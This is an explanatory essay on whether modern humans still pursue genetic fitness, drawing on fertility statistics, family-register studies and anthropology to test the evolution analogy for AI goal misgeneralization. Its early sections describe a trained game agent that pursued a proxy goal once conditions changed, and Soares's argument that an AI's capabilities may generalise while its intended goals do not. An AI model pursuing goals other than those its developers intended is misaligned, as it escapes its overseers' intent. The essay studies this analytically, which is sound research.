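# Do modern humans still pursue genetic fitness? The evidence, and what it implies for misgeneralization in AI

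## What would it mean for people to pursue genetic fitness, and why do AI researchers ask?

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they help their bearers reproduce. Over many thousands of generations, it shaped human bodies and desires, including those for food, sex, status and children. People now satisfy those desires in surroundings very different from those they evolved in, with contraception, cheap sugar and fertility clinics, and birth rates have fallen in most of the world. Biologists and psychologists disagree about how far people still pursue what selection favoured.

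Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from acting against human interests, ask because natural selection produced the only general intelligence that existed before engineers tried to build one. Selection favoured a single result, the copying of genes. If people want something else, an AI system trained by rewarding one result may also come to pursue another. Many of these researchers think condom use settles the human case, but plenty of people also want children, and some go through fertility treatment to have them. How far people have diverged from pursuing fitness depends on how one defines "fitness" and "pursuing".

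### Fitness and inclusive fitness

An individual's genetic fitness is the number of copies of its genes that it leaves in later generations, compared with others in the same population. A woman who raises three children has one and a half times the average fitness if women in her population raise two on average, but half the average if they raise six (assuming that all the children survive and reproduce equally well). If everybody doubles the size of their family, the population grows, but no gene becomes more common relative to the others.

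Counting children is only a rough way to measure this. Most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a propensity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* explains, so an organism can be fit and still have the bad luck to die childless. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may leave fewer descendants than a neighbour with a smaller brood. Even the spread around the average counts. Suppose each member of one lineage has two offspring every year, while in another lineage the number alternates between one and three. The averages are equal, yet after ten generations the steady lineage has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members and the fluctuating one has 3⁵ = 243. (The encyclopedia prints 512 for the steady lineage, which is one doubling short.)

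Relatives other than children also carry copies of a person's genes. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) pointed out that a full sibling has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of any given gene, the same as a child. The chance is a quarter for a half-sibling and an eighth for a first cousin. Hamilton therefore defined inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own offspring plus the individual's effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. An uncle's inclusive fitness doesn't include nephews who would have been born and raised without him.

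Under Hamilton's rule, which follows from this, selection favours a social behaviour when rb > c, where c is the cost to the actor's own reproduction, b is the benefit to the recipient's, and r is the relatedness between them. Suppose a woman gives up one child of her own to help her sister, who can then raise three extra children. Here c is 1, b is 3 and r is 1/2, so rb is 1.5 and selection favours the tendency to help. If she gives the same help to a first cousin, r is 1/8, so rb is only 0.375 and selection works against it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch cautions that these are the easy cases. He explains in *The philosophy of social evolution* (2017) that, in the exact version of the rule, all three quantities are averages over a whole population, and one cannot always work out r from a family tree.

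Nobody has to do this arithmetic for the rule to hold. Birch retells a 1955 example from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who imagined a rare gene that makes its bearer jump into a river to save a child, at a one in ten risk of drowning. If the child is the rescuer's own, or a sibling, the jumps save five copies of the gene for every copy lost. Haldane added that he had twice pulled people out of the water himself, with no time to make such calculations. Hamilton was also careful to say only that, under selection, each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness".

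### The argument from evolution to AI

The argument runs in five steps.

1. Selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves.
2. It did not produce minds that aim at leaving copies. It produced minds with proxies. A proxy is something a mind wants, such as sex, status or a child to raise, that led to fitness in the environment where the desire evolved.
3. As long as that environment lasted, following the proxies and pursuing fitness led to much the same behaviour, so selection had little with which to correct the difference.
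4. Humans then became clever enough to change their environment. Contraception and artificial sweeteners split the proxies from fitness, and people kept to the proxies.
5. Engineers also shape an AI system by its results, through a reward or a score. The system may therefore acquire proxies of its own, and keep them in new conditions while the intended goal drops out.

In this last outcome, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, a trained system stays capable in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. *IABIED Book Review*, a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recounts a small example in a real system from 2022. Researchers trained an AI on a video game called CoinRun and rewarded it for collecting a coin, which they always placed at the end of the level. When they later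 put the coin in random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. In training, "go to the coin", "go to the end" and even "go to the yellow thing" had all earned the same reward, so training did not favor the intended goal over the others.

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* uses the order of events to explain the second step, why selection produced proxies instead of a mind that simply wanted fitness. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An early brain could not foresee that sugar in autumn means fat in winter and offspring the next summer, but it would look for apples if they tasted good. When human ancestors began to reason, they reasoned about how to get the things that already felt rewarding. Adding a planner to the old rewards was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole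 mind around fitness. The concept of inclusive fitness was also unavailable to them, since Yudkowsky notes that no human had an explicit idea of it before the twentieth century.

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) is the classic statement of the full argument. Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to work far outside the conditions of its training, but its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this change the "sharp left turn". His central analogy is the evolution of apes into humans. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They cannot do either for the sake of fitness, because they cannot think about fitness. Humans can, but they still eat and have sex for the same reasons as apes, and, Soares writes, "they invent condoms". Ignorance of fitness therefore cannot be the whole explanation for why humans don't pursue it.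 Soares argues that many kinds of training push a mind towards accurate thinking, because it is useful in almost any environment, while nothing comparable pushes the mind towards the goals its makers intended. He grants that engineers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the difficulty and adjust the training.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), lecture notes from a course at Queen Mary University of London, uses the evolution analogy to explain inner alignment, the problem of making a trained model's own objective match the one used to train it. Hanada writes that humans act for pleasure, love and curiosity, which once aligned with leaving more offspring but no longer do, and gives contraception and the taste for sweet food as examples. Hanada presents this divergence as something that has already happened, not as a matter of degree.

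Selection can't intend anything, so it has a "goal" only in a loose sense. In a dispute over the essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a defender of the analogy between evolution and AI conceded that calling fitness the objective is "somewhat sloppy shorthand" but held that the analogy survives. That seems right here, because we can ask how closely people's choices track fitness without assuming that anyone wanted them to.

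### The objection that people want children

An early form of the opposing observation appears in *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. The essay accepts the story about condoms but treats it as incomplete. It argues that people know how to have sex without having children, yet many stop using protection because they find children meaningful. Some go through IVF (in vitro fertilization, in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body), which allows them to reproduce without the pleasure of sex. The essay concludes that humans are "somehow pretty well aligned" with the process that made them.

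This weakens the crudest version of the AI argument, in which sexual pleasure is the only proxy that matters. It does much less to weaken a version in which the wish for a child is also a proxy. The essay lists adoption among the kind things people do, and adoption satisfies that wish without passing on the parents' genes. IVF alone can't decide the matter either, because a couple who wanted a child to love and a couple who wanted to spread their genes would both use it.

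In October 2022 Soares replied to objections of this sort in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, arguing that people conflate separate claims. He argues that humans can care about their children without being fitness maximizers. He treats as a separate question how badly things would go if an AI cared about human values only as much as people care about fitness, and admits that this is more open to debate. On the human side of the comparison, people also tend to confuse four different statements.

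### Four claims about people and fitness

*People consciously aim at fitness.* This is a claim about motives, and the evidence for it would be what people say they want and which offers they would accept. Soares asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that served your fitness better, and whether you would agree to die if something would then use your atoms to spread your genes as efficiently as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would say yes to both. These thought experiments count heavily against the idea that fitness is all anybody wants, but they leave open whether some people want it among other things. In the discussion of a rebuttal called *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a participant pointed out that evolution may well have given parents their love for their children because it spread genes, but that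 this does not make spreading genes the parents' reason. The rebuttal's author later marked the essay as deprecated, having lost confidence in the word "maximizer", which the author had taken to cover even mediocre attempts made through proxies.

*People behave as if they aimed at fitness.* In this sense, people pursue fitness to the extent that they leave as many descendants as their options allow, whatever their motives. Hamilton's model predicts this behaviour for organisms in the conditions in which they evolved. It could in principle persist in modern conditions, for instance if parents with few children ended up with more great-grandchildren than parents with many. Family records spanning several generations can test that.

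Human genes have spread widely, but that is weak evidence that people pursue genetic fitness. More than eight billion people are alive, vastly more than all other apes together, and a commenter on Soares's essay remarked that if humans ever settle the galaxy, they will have outdone every other animal at increasing their fitness. Fitness as defined above compares individuals within a population, however, so the size of the species is the wrong measure. Population size is also very weak evidence of what a species is trying to do, since chickens outnumber people several times over and nobody supposes that they were trying to spread their genes.

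*Selection still acts on people.* This requires that people differ in how many children they have and that some of the difference is heritable. Researchers look for evidence of it in birth records and genetic data. Selection acts on bacteria, which have no desires, and it could act on a human population in which nobody cared about fitness. Contraception may even strengthen selection on the wish for children, since people who don't want children can now more easily avoid having them. Such selection would affect what people's descendants want, but it doesn't show what people want today.

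The AI argument is about motives and behaviour, so neither the size of the human population nor the fact that natural selection continues would refute it. The argument would be much weaker if people regularly chose to spread their genes when doing so got them less of what they otherwise want.

### Adaptation-executors and separating cases

In the standard account from evolutionary psychology, people would not choose that way because they are adaptation-executors, organisms that act on evolved desires and habits without aiming at fitness itself. The term comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology in its present form in the late 1980s. Earlier researchers had often modelled animals as if they maximized inclusive fitness, mostly as a convenient simplification. Tooby and Cosmides instead described organisms as having a set of specialized mechanisms, each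 tied to some part of life that used to matter for reproduction.

Taste is the usual example. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) describes how taste buds led people to sugar and fat when these were the scarcest and most valuable foods, and still do now that both are cheap and harmful in excess. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste tracked fitness itself, people on a diet with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious.

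In an unchanged environment, an adaptation-executor and a fitness-maximizer behave alike. Both eat ripe fruit and raise their children. We can only tell them apart when spreading their genes and satisfying an evolved desire call for different choices. Researchers created a similar situation for an AI agent by moving the coin in CoinRun.

Contraception is the best-known human case, but it shows only that the desire for sex can diverge from fitness. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because couples who postpone or space their children may raise more of them successfully. Cases where fitness conflicts with the wish for a child are more informative.

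| Case | Choice that spreads one's genes | Choice that satisfies the wish to raise a child |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting an unrelated child | Decline, and spend the effort on one's own or relatives' children | Accept |
| Donating sperm or eggs anonymously | Donate as often as possible | No reason to donate, since the donor raises nobody |
| Carrying a child from a donor's egg | Decline, since the mother passes on none of her own genes (her partner may pass on his) | Accept |
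| Replacing all of a child's DNA with other molecules that prevent disease | Refuse | Accept, if the child is healthy and otherwise the same |

The last case is hypothetical and comes from *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The piece predicts that most parents would come to welcome such a treatment once it had proved safe and cheap, because people have so far taken up each technology that gave them more of what they like, regardless of its effect on their fitness. People already face the choices in the other three cases, so there are records of what they do.

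Those records need careful interpretation. An infertile couple who adopt did not turn down a genetic child, so their choice shows that people can want a child without a genetic tie, but not how much they would have given up to have one. A man who never donates sperm may not care about spreading his genes, or he may never have considered donating, or a clinic may have rejected him. The best evidence comes from people who could have had either outcome with similar effort and expense, or who tried for one and settled for the other. A woman who accepts a donor's egg only after several attempts with her own has shown that she valued the genetic tie but wanted a child more.

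## Do small families in rich societies defeat genetic fitness or serve it?

If people behaved as though they aimed at fitness, those with plenty of food, medicine and money would use them to leave more descendants. Instead, birth rates have fallen in most places where people have grown richer. This is probably the strongest evidence that people no longer pursue fitness, but birth rates alone don't prove it. Fitness is relative, so if every family shrinks by the same proportion, nobody's fitness changes. A couple who put all their effort into two children might also have more great-grandchildren than a couple who had six. Researchers can test this only by comparing families within one population over several generations.

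### Birth rates, childlessness and the wish for children

Demographers usually compare countries by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates by age. A population with a rate below about 2.1, known as the replacement rate, eventually shrinks unless immigrants make up the difference. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives a world rate of 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, according to IISD's summary of the same figures, *Global population to peak this century*. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports a newer, lower estimate from a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think the world has now probably dropped below replacement. They expect the world's population to peak in 2056,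 about three decades earlier than the UN does.

CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026) gives a provisional count of 3,606,400 births. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, calculated from CDC data that the US total fertility rate had fallen to a record low of 1.57 children per woman. Finland's rate was 1.25 in 2024, the lowest since its records began in 1776, according to Statistics Finland's *Births 2024*. It recovered only to 1.30 the next year.

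South Korea's rate is lower than any of these. It was 0.72 in 2023, then the lowest in the world (BusinessWorld, *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*). It has since risen to 0.8, with 254,300 births in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). The Korean research institute KIHASA links the start of this recovery to a growing number of women in their early thirties, and perhaps to weddings and births that couples had postponed during the pandemic, so the rise need not mean that Koreans want larger families. If the rate stayed at 0.8, each generation would be less than two-fifths the size of the one before.

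When people postpone births, the total fertility rate exaggerates the decline in fertility because it leaves out the children they will have later. But the number of children people end up with has also fallen. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2023) used Norway's population registers to follow men born between 1950 and 1981. Across those birth years, the average number of children a man had by age 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5, and the share of men who were childless almost doubled.

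Childlessness also explains much of the recent fall in fertility in Finland. *20 proposals to support fertility* (Rotkirch, 2025), a report for the Finnish government, attributes the decline since 2011 mainly to a drop in first births. The Nomad Today reports that 18.8% of native-language speakers in Finland aged 45 to 49 were childless in 2018, and that the share was highest, at 22.5%, among women with only a basic education. This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that women are giving up children for their careers.

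Most people still want children. Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of respondents either had children or wanted them. But wanting children is very different from wanting as many as possible, and someone with one or two can fully satisfy the wish to be a parent.

Larger families still seem possible in modern life. The small Finnish municipality of Luoto had a total fertility rate of 3.64 for 2021 to 2024. The rate in the city of Turku was 1.03 for 2022 to 2025, according to Statistics Finland's *Births 2025*. Both places have the same laws and welfare state.

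### Wealth and children on Ifaluk

Anthropologists and biologists were arguing about wealth and family size in the 1980s, long before AI researchers did. Many of them worked in sociobiology, which explains social behaviour as a product of natural selection. *Those Who Can Do* (Turke and Betzig, 1985) starts from the strong premise that people behave in ways that maximize their reproductive success, through their own descendants or through other relatives. The anthropologist William Irons had already derived a testable prediction from this premise, that people who do best at whatever goals their culture strives for should have the most children.

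Turke and Betzig tested the prediction on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll with 446 inhabitants. The islanders lived mainly on taro, breadfruit and fish, but since the Second World War the American administration had paid a few of the men to work as teachers and health workers. Turke and Betzig recorded how many children every living man had fathered at each age and added up the averages, much as demographers do for the total fertility rate. By this estimate, a man who had ever held a salaried job would father 7.99 children in his lifetime, compared with 4.05 for a man with neither a salary nor a chiefly position.

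Traditional status made less difference. Chiefs, their likely successors and their advisors averaged 5.63 children as a group, but the seven male chiefs averaged 3.30, fewer than ordinary men. Turke and Betzig suspected that venereal disease had left some of the chiefs sterile. With so few chiefs, one or two such cases would have been enough to hide any advantage. The most striking figure, an estimated 11.10 children for men in full-time jobs, is also unreliable, because the rates above the age of 35 came from a single man.

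Wealth seems to have led to more children here, not the other way round. Nearly all the salaried men had got their jobs before they started a family or soon after, and islanders under 20 did too little work to make their fathers rich. Salaried men and their wives also started having children earlier. Their families ate better, and Turke and Betzig thought that imported baby food might have let mothers wean sooner and conceive again.

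This could all have happened without anyone aiming at fitness. A man who wanted an attractive young wife and good food for his family would have had the same number of children as a man who wanted to spread his genes. One islander told the anthropologists that "most of us spend our time trying to make babies", but he may have been joking about sex. The evidence from Ifaluk supports the claim that people there behaved as though they pursued fitness, but we can learn little from it about their motives.

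### Vining's problem and Pérusse's answer

A year later, the demographer Daniel Vining argued in *Social versus reproductive success* (1986) that the prediction fails in modern cities. He reviewed evidence that people with more wealth, more success and higher measured aptitude had fewer children. He found the opposite pattern only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, an unusual period of rising fertility, and remarked that sociobiologists cited these cohorts most often. Vining argued that the people best able to support children were having fewer than their neighbours, and so had lower relative fitness. His subtitle called this mismatch between social and reproductive success "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology". Liu and Lummaa (2013) credit his challenge with drawing evolutionary biologists to the study of falling fertility.

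In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), Pérusse tried to defend the evolutionary explanation by measuring sex as well as births in a representative sample of French Canadian men. As in earlier research, a man's social status did not correlate with how many children he had. Pérusse then used how often each man had sex to estimate how many children he could have fathered. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this potential fertility. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would have had substantially more children without contraception and monogamy.

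The estimate assumes that men and their partners would have behaved the same way without contraception, which is doubtful because they would have known that sex was likely to lead to a child. Even if we accept the estimate, Pérusse's result supports the AI researchers more than their critics. The men's status still brought them sex, a proxy for fitness, but the sex no longer led to children. Pérusse's data support his narrower claim that evolutionary explanations are useful for understanding modern behaviour, but they don't show that the men were still pursuing fitness.

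*The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* (Stulp, Sear and Barrett, 2016) describes how evolutionary psychologists dismissed research on family size in modern societies as "counting babies". They reasoned that if people are adaptation-executors, the number of children they have in a modern city reveals little about what their desires are for. Human behavioural ecologists, who study how people adjust their behaviour to local conditions, answered that people might be flexible enough to behave adaptively even in new surroundings, so researchers have to measure whether they do.

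Stulp and colleagues favour measuring fitness because, without counting children, researchers can only assume that modern behaviour reduces it. Psychologists should accept this argument too. Stulp and colleagues add that most behavioural ecologists, like the psychologists, doubt that people have any general mechanism for maximizing fitness. The two camps therefore disagreed less about people's motives than about whether evolved desires still increase fitness.

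### What the Nordic registers add

Vining's inverse relation does not hold everywhere, at least for men. Bratsberg and Rogeberg studied 953,692 Norwegian men, using the cognitive tests that almost all young men took for military service and the registers that list their children. Men with higher scores became fathers later but had more children on average. The relation stayed much the same across all 32 birth years, while women's education and employment rose and contraception and abortion became easier to obtain. Bratsberg and Rogeberg note that researchers also found a strong positive relation among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, and that fertility in both countries also varies strongly with education and earnings.

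These men had their children well after 1960, so Vining's exceptional period can't explain the result. But the difference is small. Bratsberg and Rogeberg took the men whom the registers followed to age 50 and compared their average test score with an average that counted each man once for every child he had. The second average was higher by the equivalent of about half an IQ point. By comparison, salaried men on Ifaluk had twice as many children as ordinary men.

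Most of the Norwegian difference arises because the lowest-scoring men were the most likely to remain childless. Among men who had one child, those with higher scores were more likely to have another, but among men with larger families, those with lower scores were more likely to. Ability and the advantages that go with it seem to help Norwegian men become fathers without leading them to have big families. This is what one would expect if men wanted a partner and a child or two, rather than as many descendants as possible, and if abler men found it easier to get what they wanted.

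Only men had to take the test, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg point out that other studies report a stronger negative relation between ability and fertility among women. So we can't tell from the Norwegian data whether people with higher scores leave more descendants overall. Finding out whether such differences are changing the population's genes requires genetic data.

### Fewer children, more grandchildren?

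The best argument that small families serve genetic fitness comes from the study of birds. In the 1940s the ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that leaves them with the most surviving young, which is often fewer than they could lay. Mace applies the same reasoning to people in *When not to have another baby*, and points out that a "Darwinian demon" who reproduced at the maximum possible rate would not succeed in the real world. Perhaps a couple in Seoul or Helsinki who pay for one child's long education are also increasing their reproductive success by having fewer children than they could.

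If the defence is right, couples with some intermediate number of children should have the most grandchildren. A couple's number of grandchildren is their number of children multiplied by the average number of children each of those has, so a larger family yields fewer grandchildren only if having more siblings reduces that average enough to outweigh the extra children. For a couple with two children to have as many grandchildren as a couple with four, each of the two must have, on average, twice as many children as each of the four.

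People have faced this kind of trade-off. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) uses Finnish church registers to follow 437 mothers born between 1709 and 1815, along with their 2,888 children and 6,470 grandchildren. Crops often failed, and fewer than half of the children survived to have children themselves. Women from landless families averaged 5.9 births and 12.3 grandchildren, while women from landowning families averaged 7.5 and 18.2.

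For the landless women, each birth after about the seventh added fewer grandchildren than the one before. There was no such decline for the landowners. Children from large landowning families were also less likely to survive and reproduce, but those who did had larger families of their own, which made up for the loss. So if people adjusted family size to maximize fitness, they should have had more children as they became richer. Even for the poorer, landless women, further births began to add fewer grandchildren only at family sizes far larger than today's.

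Iceland's national genealogy provides a much larger sample. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (Lynch, 2016) analysed 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919, before Icelandic families became small. People with more siblings lived shorter lives and had slightly fewer children, about 0.07 fewer for each additional sibling. Multiplying Lynch's averages by family size gives the following approximate numbers of grandchildren.

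| Children in the family | Average number of children each went on to have | Resulting grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 2.38 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 2.33 | 18.6 |
| 11 | 2.18 | 24.0 |

The number of grandchildren rises with family size throughout the table. If each additional sibling always reduced a person's number of children by 0.07, a family of *n* children would produce *n* × (2.78 − 0.07*n*) grandchildren, which peaks at about twenty children. The true reduction may have been larger. Icelanders born between 1710 and 1730 have an average lifespan of 63.7 years in the genealogy, which is implausibly long for the time and suggests that the early records miss many infants who died. If those infants came mostly from large families, the table overstates the success of large families. But the missing deaths would have to be extremely common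 for two children to yield more grandchildren than six.

Both populations lived before modern schools and labour markets, which let parents spend far more on each child. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues therefore looked for an optimum among men in New Mexico, using data from 1990 to 1993. According to Gillespie and colleagues, Kaplan's team found no sign that the men's family sizes maximized fitness. Men with more children did have children with less education and lower incomes. The sample was not ideal, because it included only men, recruited them opportunistically, and covered too few generations to rule out a later benefit from having fewer children.

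A Swedish study, *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012), came closer to a proper test. It followed 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and traced their biological descendants up to 2009, when all of their grandchildren and many of their great-grandchildren had been born. The cohort averaged only 1.7 children each, although many had started their families before the contraceptive pill existed, so the pill can't have caused small families in Sweden, even if it later made them easier to achieve.

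By 2009, some families had reached later generations than others, so counting descendants would have favoured people whose families reproduced young. Goodman and colleagues instead estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member and added up the results. A grandchild predicted to have two more children, for example, contributed 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 to the total.

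The study found no intermediate optimum in this measure of long-term fitness. Scores rose almost linearly with the number of children a person had, even for the largest families, and this held for people from both high-status and low-status backgrounds. The number of children accounted for 71% of the variation in the score, and the number of grandchildren for 94%. Some correlation is inevitable, since nobody has grandchildren without having children first. The almost straight line is more informative, because a serious penalty for growing up in a large family would have bent it downwards.

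Goodman and colleagues also looked at the cohort members' own parents. People whose parents had seven or more children had slightly higher long-term fitness than people whose parents had one or two, but their school marks were lower by about a third of a standard deviation and their incomes by about a fifth of one. *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* (Lawson, Makoli and Goodman, 2013), a later analysis of the same cohort, reports that 16% of people with no siblings went to university, compared with under 5% of those with five or more. Some of the advantages of having few siblings were still visible among the grandchildren, though they shrank with each generation.

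The advantages did not lead to more descendants. Children of high-status parents had more children than others, especially the sons, because low-status men more often stayed childless. Among the grandchildren, the difference was gone. The great-grandchildren had fewer children than others by 2009, mainly because they had started later and many had not finished having children.

### Could the benefit come later?

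No study assigned couples a family size at random, and couples with large families may have been healthier or had more help. Part of the apparent benefit of having many children may therefore come from whatever allowed couples to have them, which makes the exact slope of the Swedish line uncertain. But only an enormous bias could hide a real advantage for small families, because children from small families did not go on to have more children themselves.

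Defenders of small families can also argue that the benefit takes longer to appear. Rich families might survive a famine or war that wiped out poor ones, and a line that had stayed small and wealthy for two centuries would then have more living descendants. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016) reviews models of this kind and reports that modelers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which small families that reproduce late end up with more descendants. It concludes that nobody has yet shown small families turning their advantages into more descendants. A future catastrophe could still prove the defenders right, but it would have to be severe enough to offset many generations of slower reproduction.

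Goodman and colleagues counted only direct descendants, but people with few children might still increase their inclusive fitness by helping their brothers and sisters have more. By Hamilton's rule, someone who gives up one child would have to make two extra nieces or nephews possible to break even. This surely happens in some families, but it can't be the usual explanation for small families, because most people's brothers and sisters have small families too.

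### Why parents stop at two

If small families don't increase fitness, researchers still have to explain why people choose them. According to Goodman and colleagues, Kaplan argues that humans evolved to seek wealth and status and to balance the number of their children against these goals. For most of human history this increased fitness, because status helped children survive and find partners. In a modern economy almost all children survive, but parents can spend almost without limit on education, so they keep investing in each child long after this stops producing more descendants.

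On Kaplan's account, parents have few children partly because they care so much about how each one does. A child's success is then itself a proxy that no longer tracks fitness, and the people who pursue it are devoted parents. The familiar story about condoms doesn't cover them. The Swedish results fit Kaplan's account well, because parents of small families had the better-educated and richer children he supposes they wanted, but ended up with fewer descendants.

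They fit other accounts too. Colleran describes several in which people learn from those around them how many children to have. People may imitate the successful, who may have succeeded partly by having few children. Or people may once have lived among relatives who encouraged them to have children, and now spend more of their time with others who have no stake in it. In that case someone who strongly wants children might still stop at two because everybody else does. Family records contain no information about motives, so the Uppsala study can't show whether parents were imitating others or were ambitious for their children.

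### Family limitation among foragers

Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that the story about modern contraception starts from a false picture of the past, because people have always limited their families. They could kill or neglect a newborn. Foragers, for whom children are a burden for many years, have long had smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. In his view, evolution gave people a desire for children along with many other desires, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. He takes up the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is now returning people to the habits of foragers, which would make low birth rates a normal result of this old mechanism.

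His evidence comes from quotations in the textbook *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, who foraged in the forests of Paraguay, killed or abandoned about one-fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Ayoreo women in Bolivia often had several short relationships before settling down with a partner, and frequently buried babies from these relationships at birth. During one period of fieldwork, 54 of 141 births (38%) ended in infanticide. The textbook also cites a survey of foraging societies that linked infanticide to the difficulty of carrying more than one small child from camp to camp.

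These reports show that parents limited their families without modern technology, often with terrible suffering. They don't show whether this increased the parents' fitness, but it could have if a newborn endangered an older child. Suppose a mother on the move has a two-year-old with a 70% chance of growing up if it is the only child she has to carry and feed. If she also keeps a new baby, each child has only a 30% chance. Keeping both gives her an expected 0.6 surviving children, while keeping only the older one gives her 0.7, plus the chance of another baby in a year or two. In such conditions, selection would favour parents who sometimes gave up a child, however much they suffered from it.

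Some of the anthropology fits this reasoning. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a review of why parents stop investing in offspring, !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where there are more predators, which delays the next pregnancy. Gillespie and colleagues cite research in which children survived best when births were moderately spaced. They also cite a finding that having twins increased a mother's fitness only where food was plentiful and reliable.

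Other research points the opposite way. Gillespie and colleagues cite studies of contemporary hunter-gatherers, including the Ache and the !Kung, in which mothers who had more children, or had them faster, had children who did better. Taken at face value, this would mean that forager mothers gained nothing by limiting or delaying births. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that differences between families hide the harm done by extra births. A strong, well-fed mother with helpful relatives can have many children and keep them healthy, while a weak one can do neither, so larger families and healthier children go together even if every mother would do worse by having one more child. That is plausible, but the case for adaptive restraint among foragers then rests more on theory and scattered findings than on counts of grandchildren.

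Some of the restraint may not have served fitness, either. According to the textbook passage that Sotala quotes, Ache parents put their own welfare ahead of their children's. An Ayoreo woman who buried a baby born before she had a steady partner may have improved her chances of raising later children, or she may have wanted to avoid years of hardship alone, or quite possibly both.

Over the long run, however, foragers could limit births only so far before their population died out, and modern societies have not yet faced that limit. In a reply to Sotala's essay, one commenter guessed that even foragers have enough children to replace themselves, and arithmetic supports this for any population that lasted. A population that averaged 1.5 children per woman when it needed 2.1 would shrink to about 3.5% of its original size in ten generations. Because many forager children died young, women would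 have needed far more than 2.1 births each to keep the population stable. Forager populations that restricted births as much as South Koreans or Finns do now would have died out long before anthropologists could study them.

Sotala replied that birth rates have been falling for a relatively short time and may not keep falling, and that most people still want children and make considerable efforts to have them. Both points are fair, and the first depends partly on whether selection is already favouring people who want larger families. He is probably also right that humans have long weighed children against other things, but this habit affects fitness differently once another baby no longer endangers existing children. If a forager mother had another baby, an older child could die as a result, whereas for the parents in Uppsala another baby meant somewhat lower school marks for their other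 children, and more grandchildren.

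## Do people want children who carry their genes, or simply children?

Parents who stop at two children nearly always conceive both. They may do so because they want children who carry their genes, in which case people with small families would still be pursuing fitness to some degree. But for most couples, conceiving is the easiest way to get a baby, so they might do it even if they didn't care about genes. Adoption is more revealing because it gives people a child to raise without adding to their genetic descendants.

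### How many people adopt

Far more people consider adopting a child than ever adopt one. *Adoption-related Behaviors Among Women Aged 18–44 in the United States* (Ugwu and Nugent, 2018) uses a large national survey from 2011 to 2015, in which 37.7% of women had ever considered adopting, 1.2% were trying to adopt at the time, and 0.7% had adopted. Many of the women were still young, but even among those aged 35 to 44, only 1.3% had adopted. In the 2015–2019 round of the survey, 4.7% of women aged 18 to 49 had taken steps to adopt and 1.3% had adopted, according to CDC's *Key Statistics from the National Survey of Family Growth*.

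Women who have trouble conceiving are more interested in adoption than other women. In Ugwu and Nugent's data, 52.6% of women with current fertility problems had considered adopting, compared with 35.3% of other women, and they were almost four times as likely to be trying to adopt (3.3% against 0.9%). So some women do treat adoption as a substitute for having a biological child. But for each woman with fertility problems who was trying to adopt, about fifteen others had considered it and weren't trying, though "considered" may mean no more than a passing thought.

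These figures also overstate how often people take in a stranger's child, because they include women who adopted a partner's or a relative's child. Segal, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Do parents favor their adoptive or biological children*, put the share of recently adopted children with no biological tie to their adopters at 59%. Adopting a relative need not conflict with genetic fitness. A woman who adopts her sister's orphaned daughter raises a child who shares a quarter of her genes, and by Hamilton's rule, selection can favour that.

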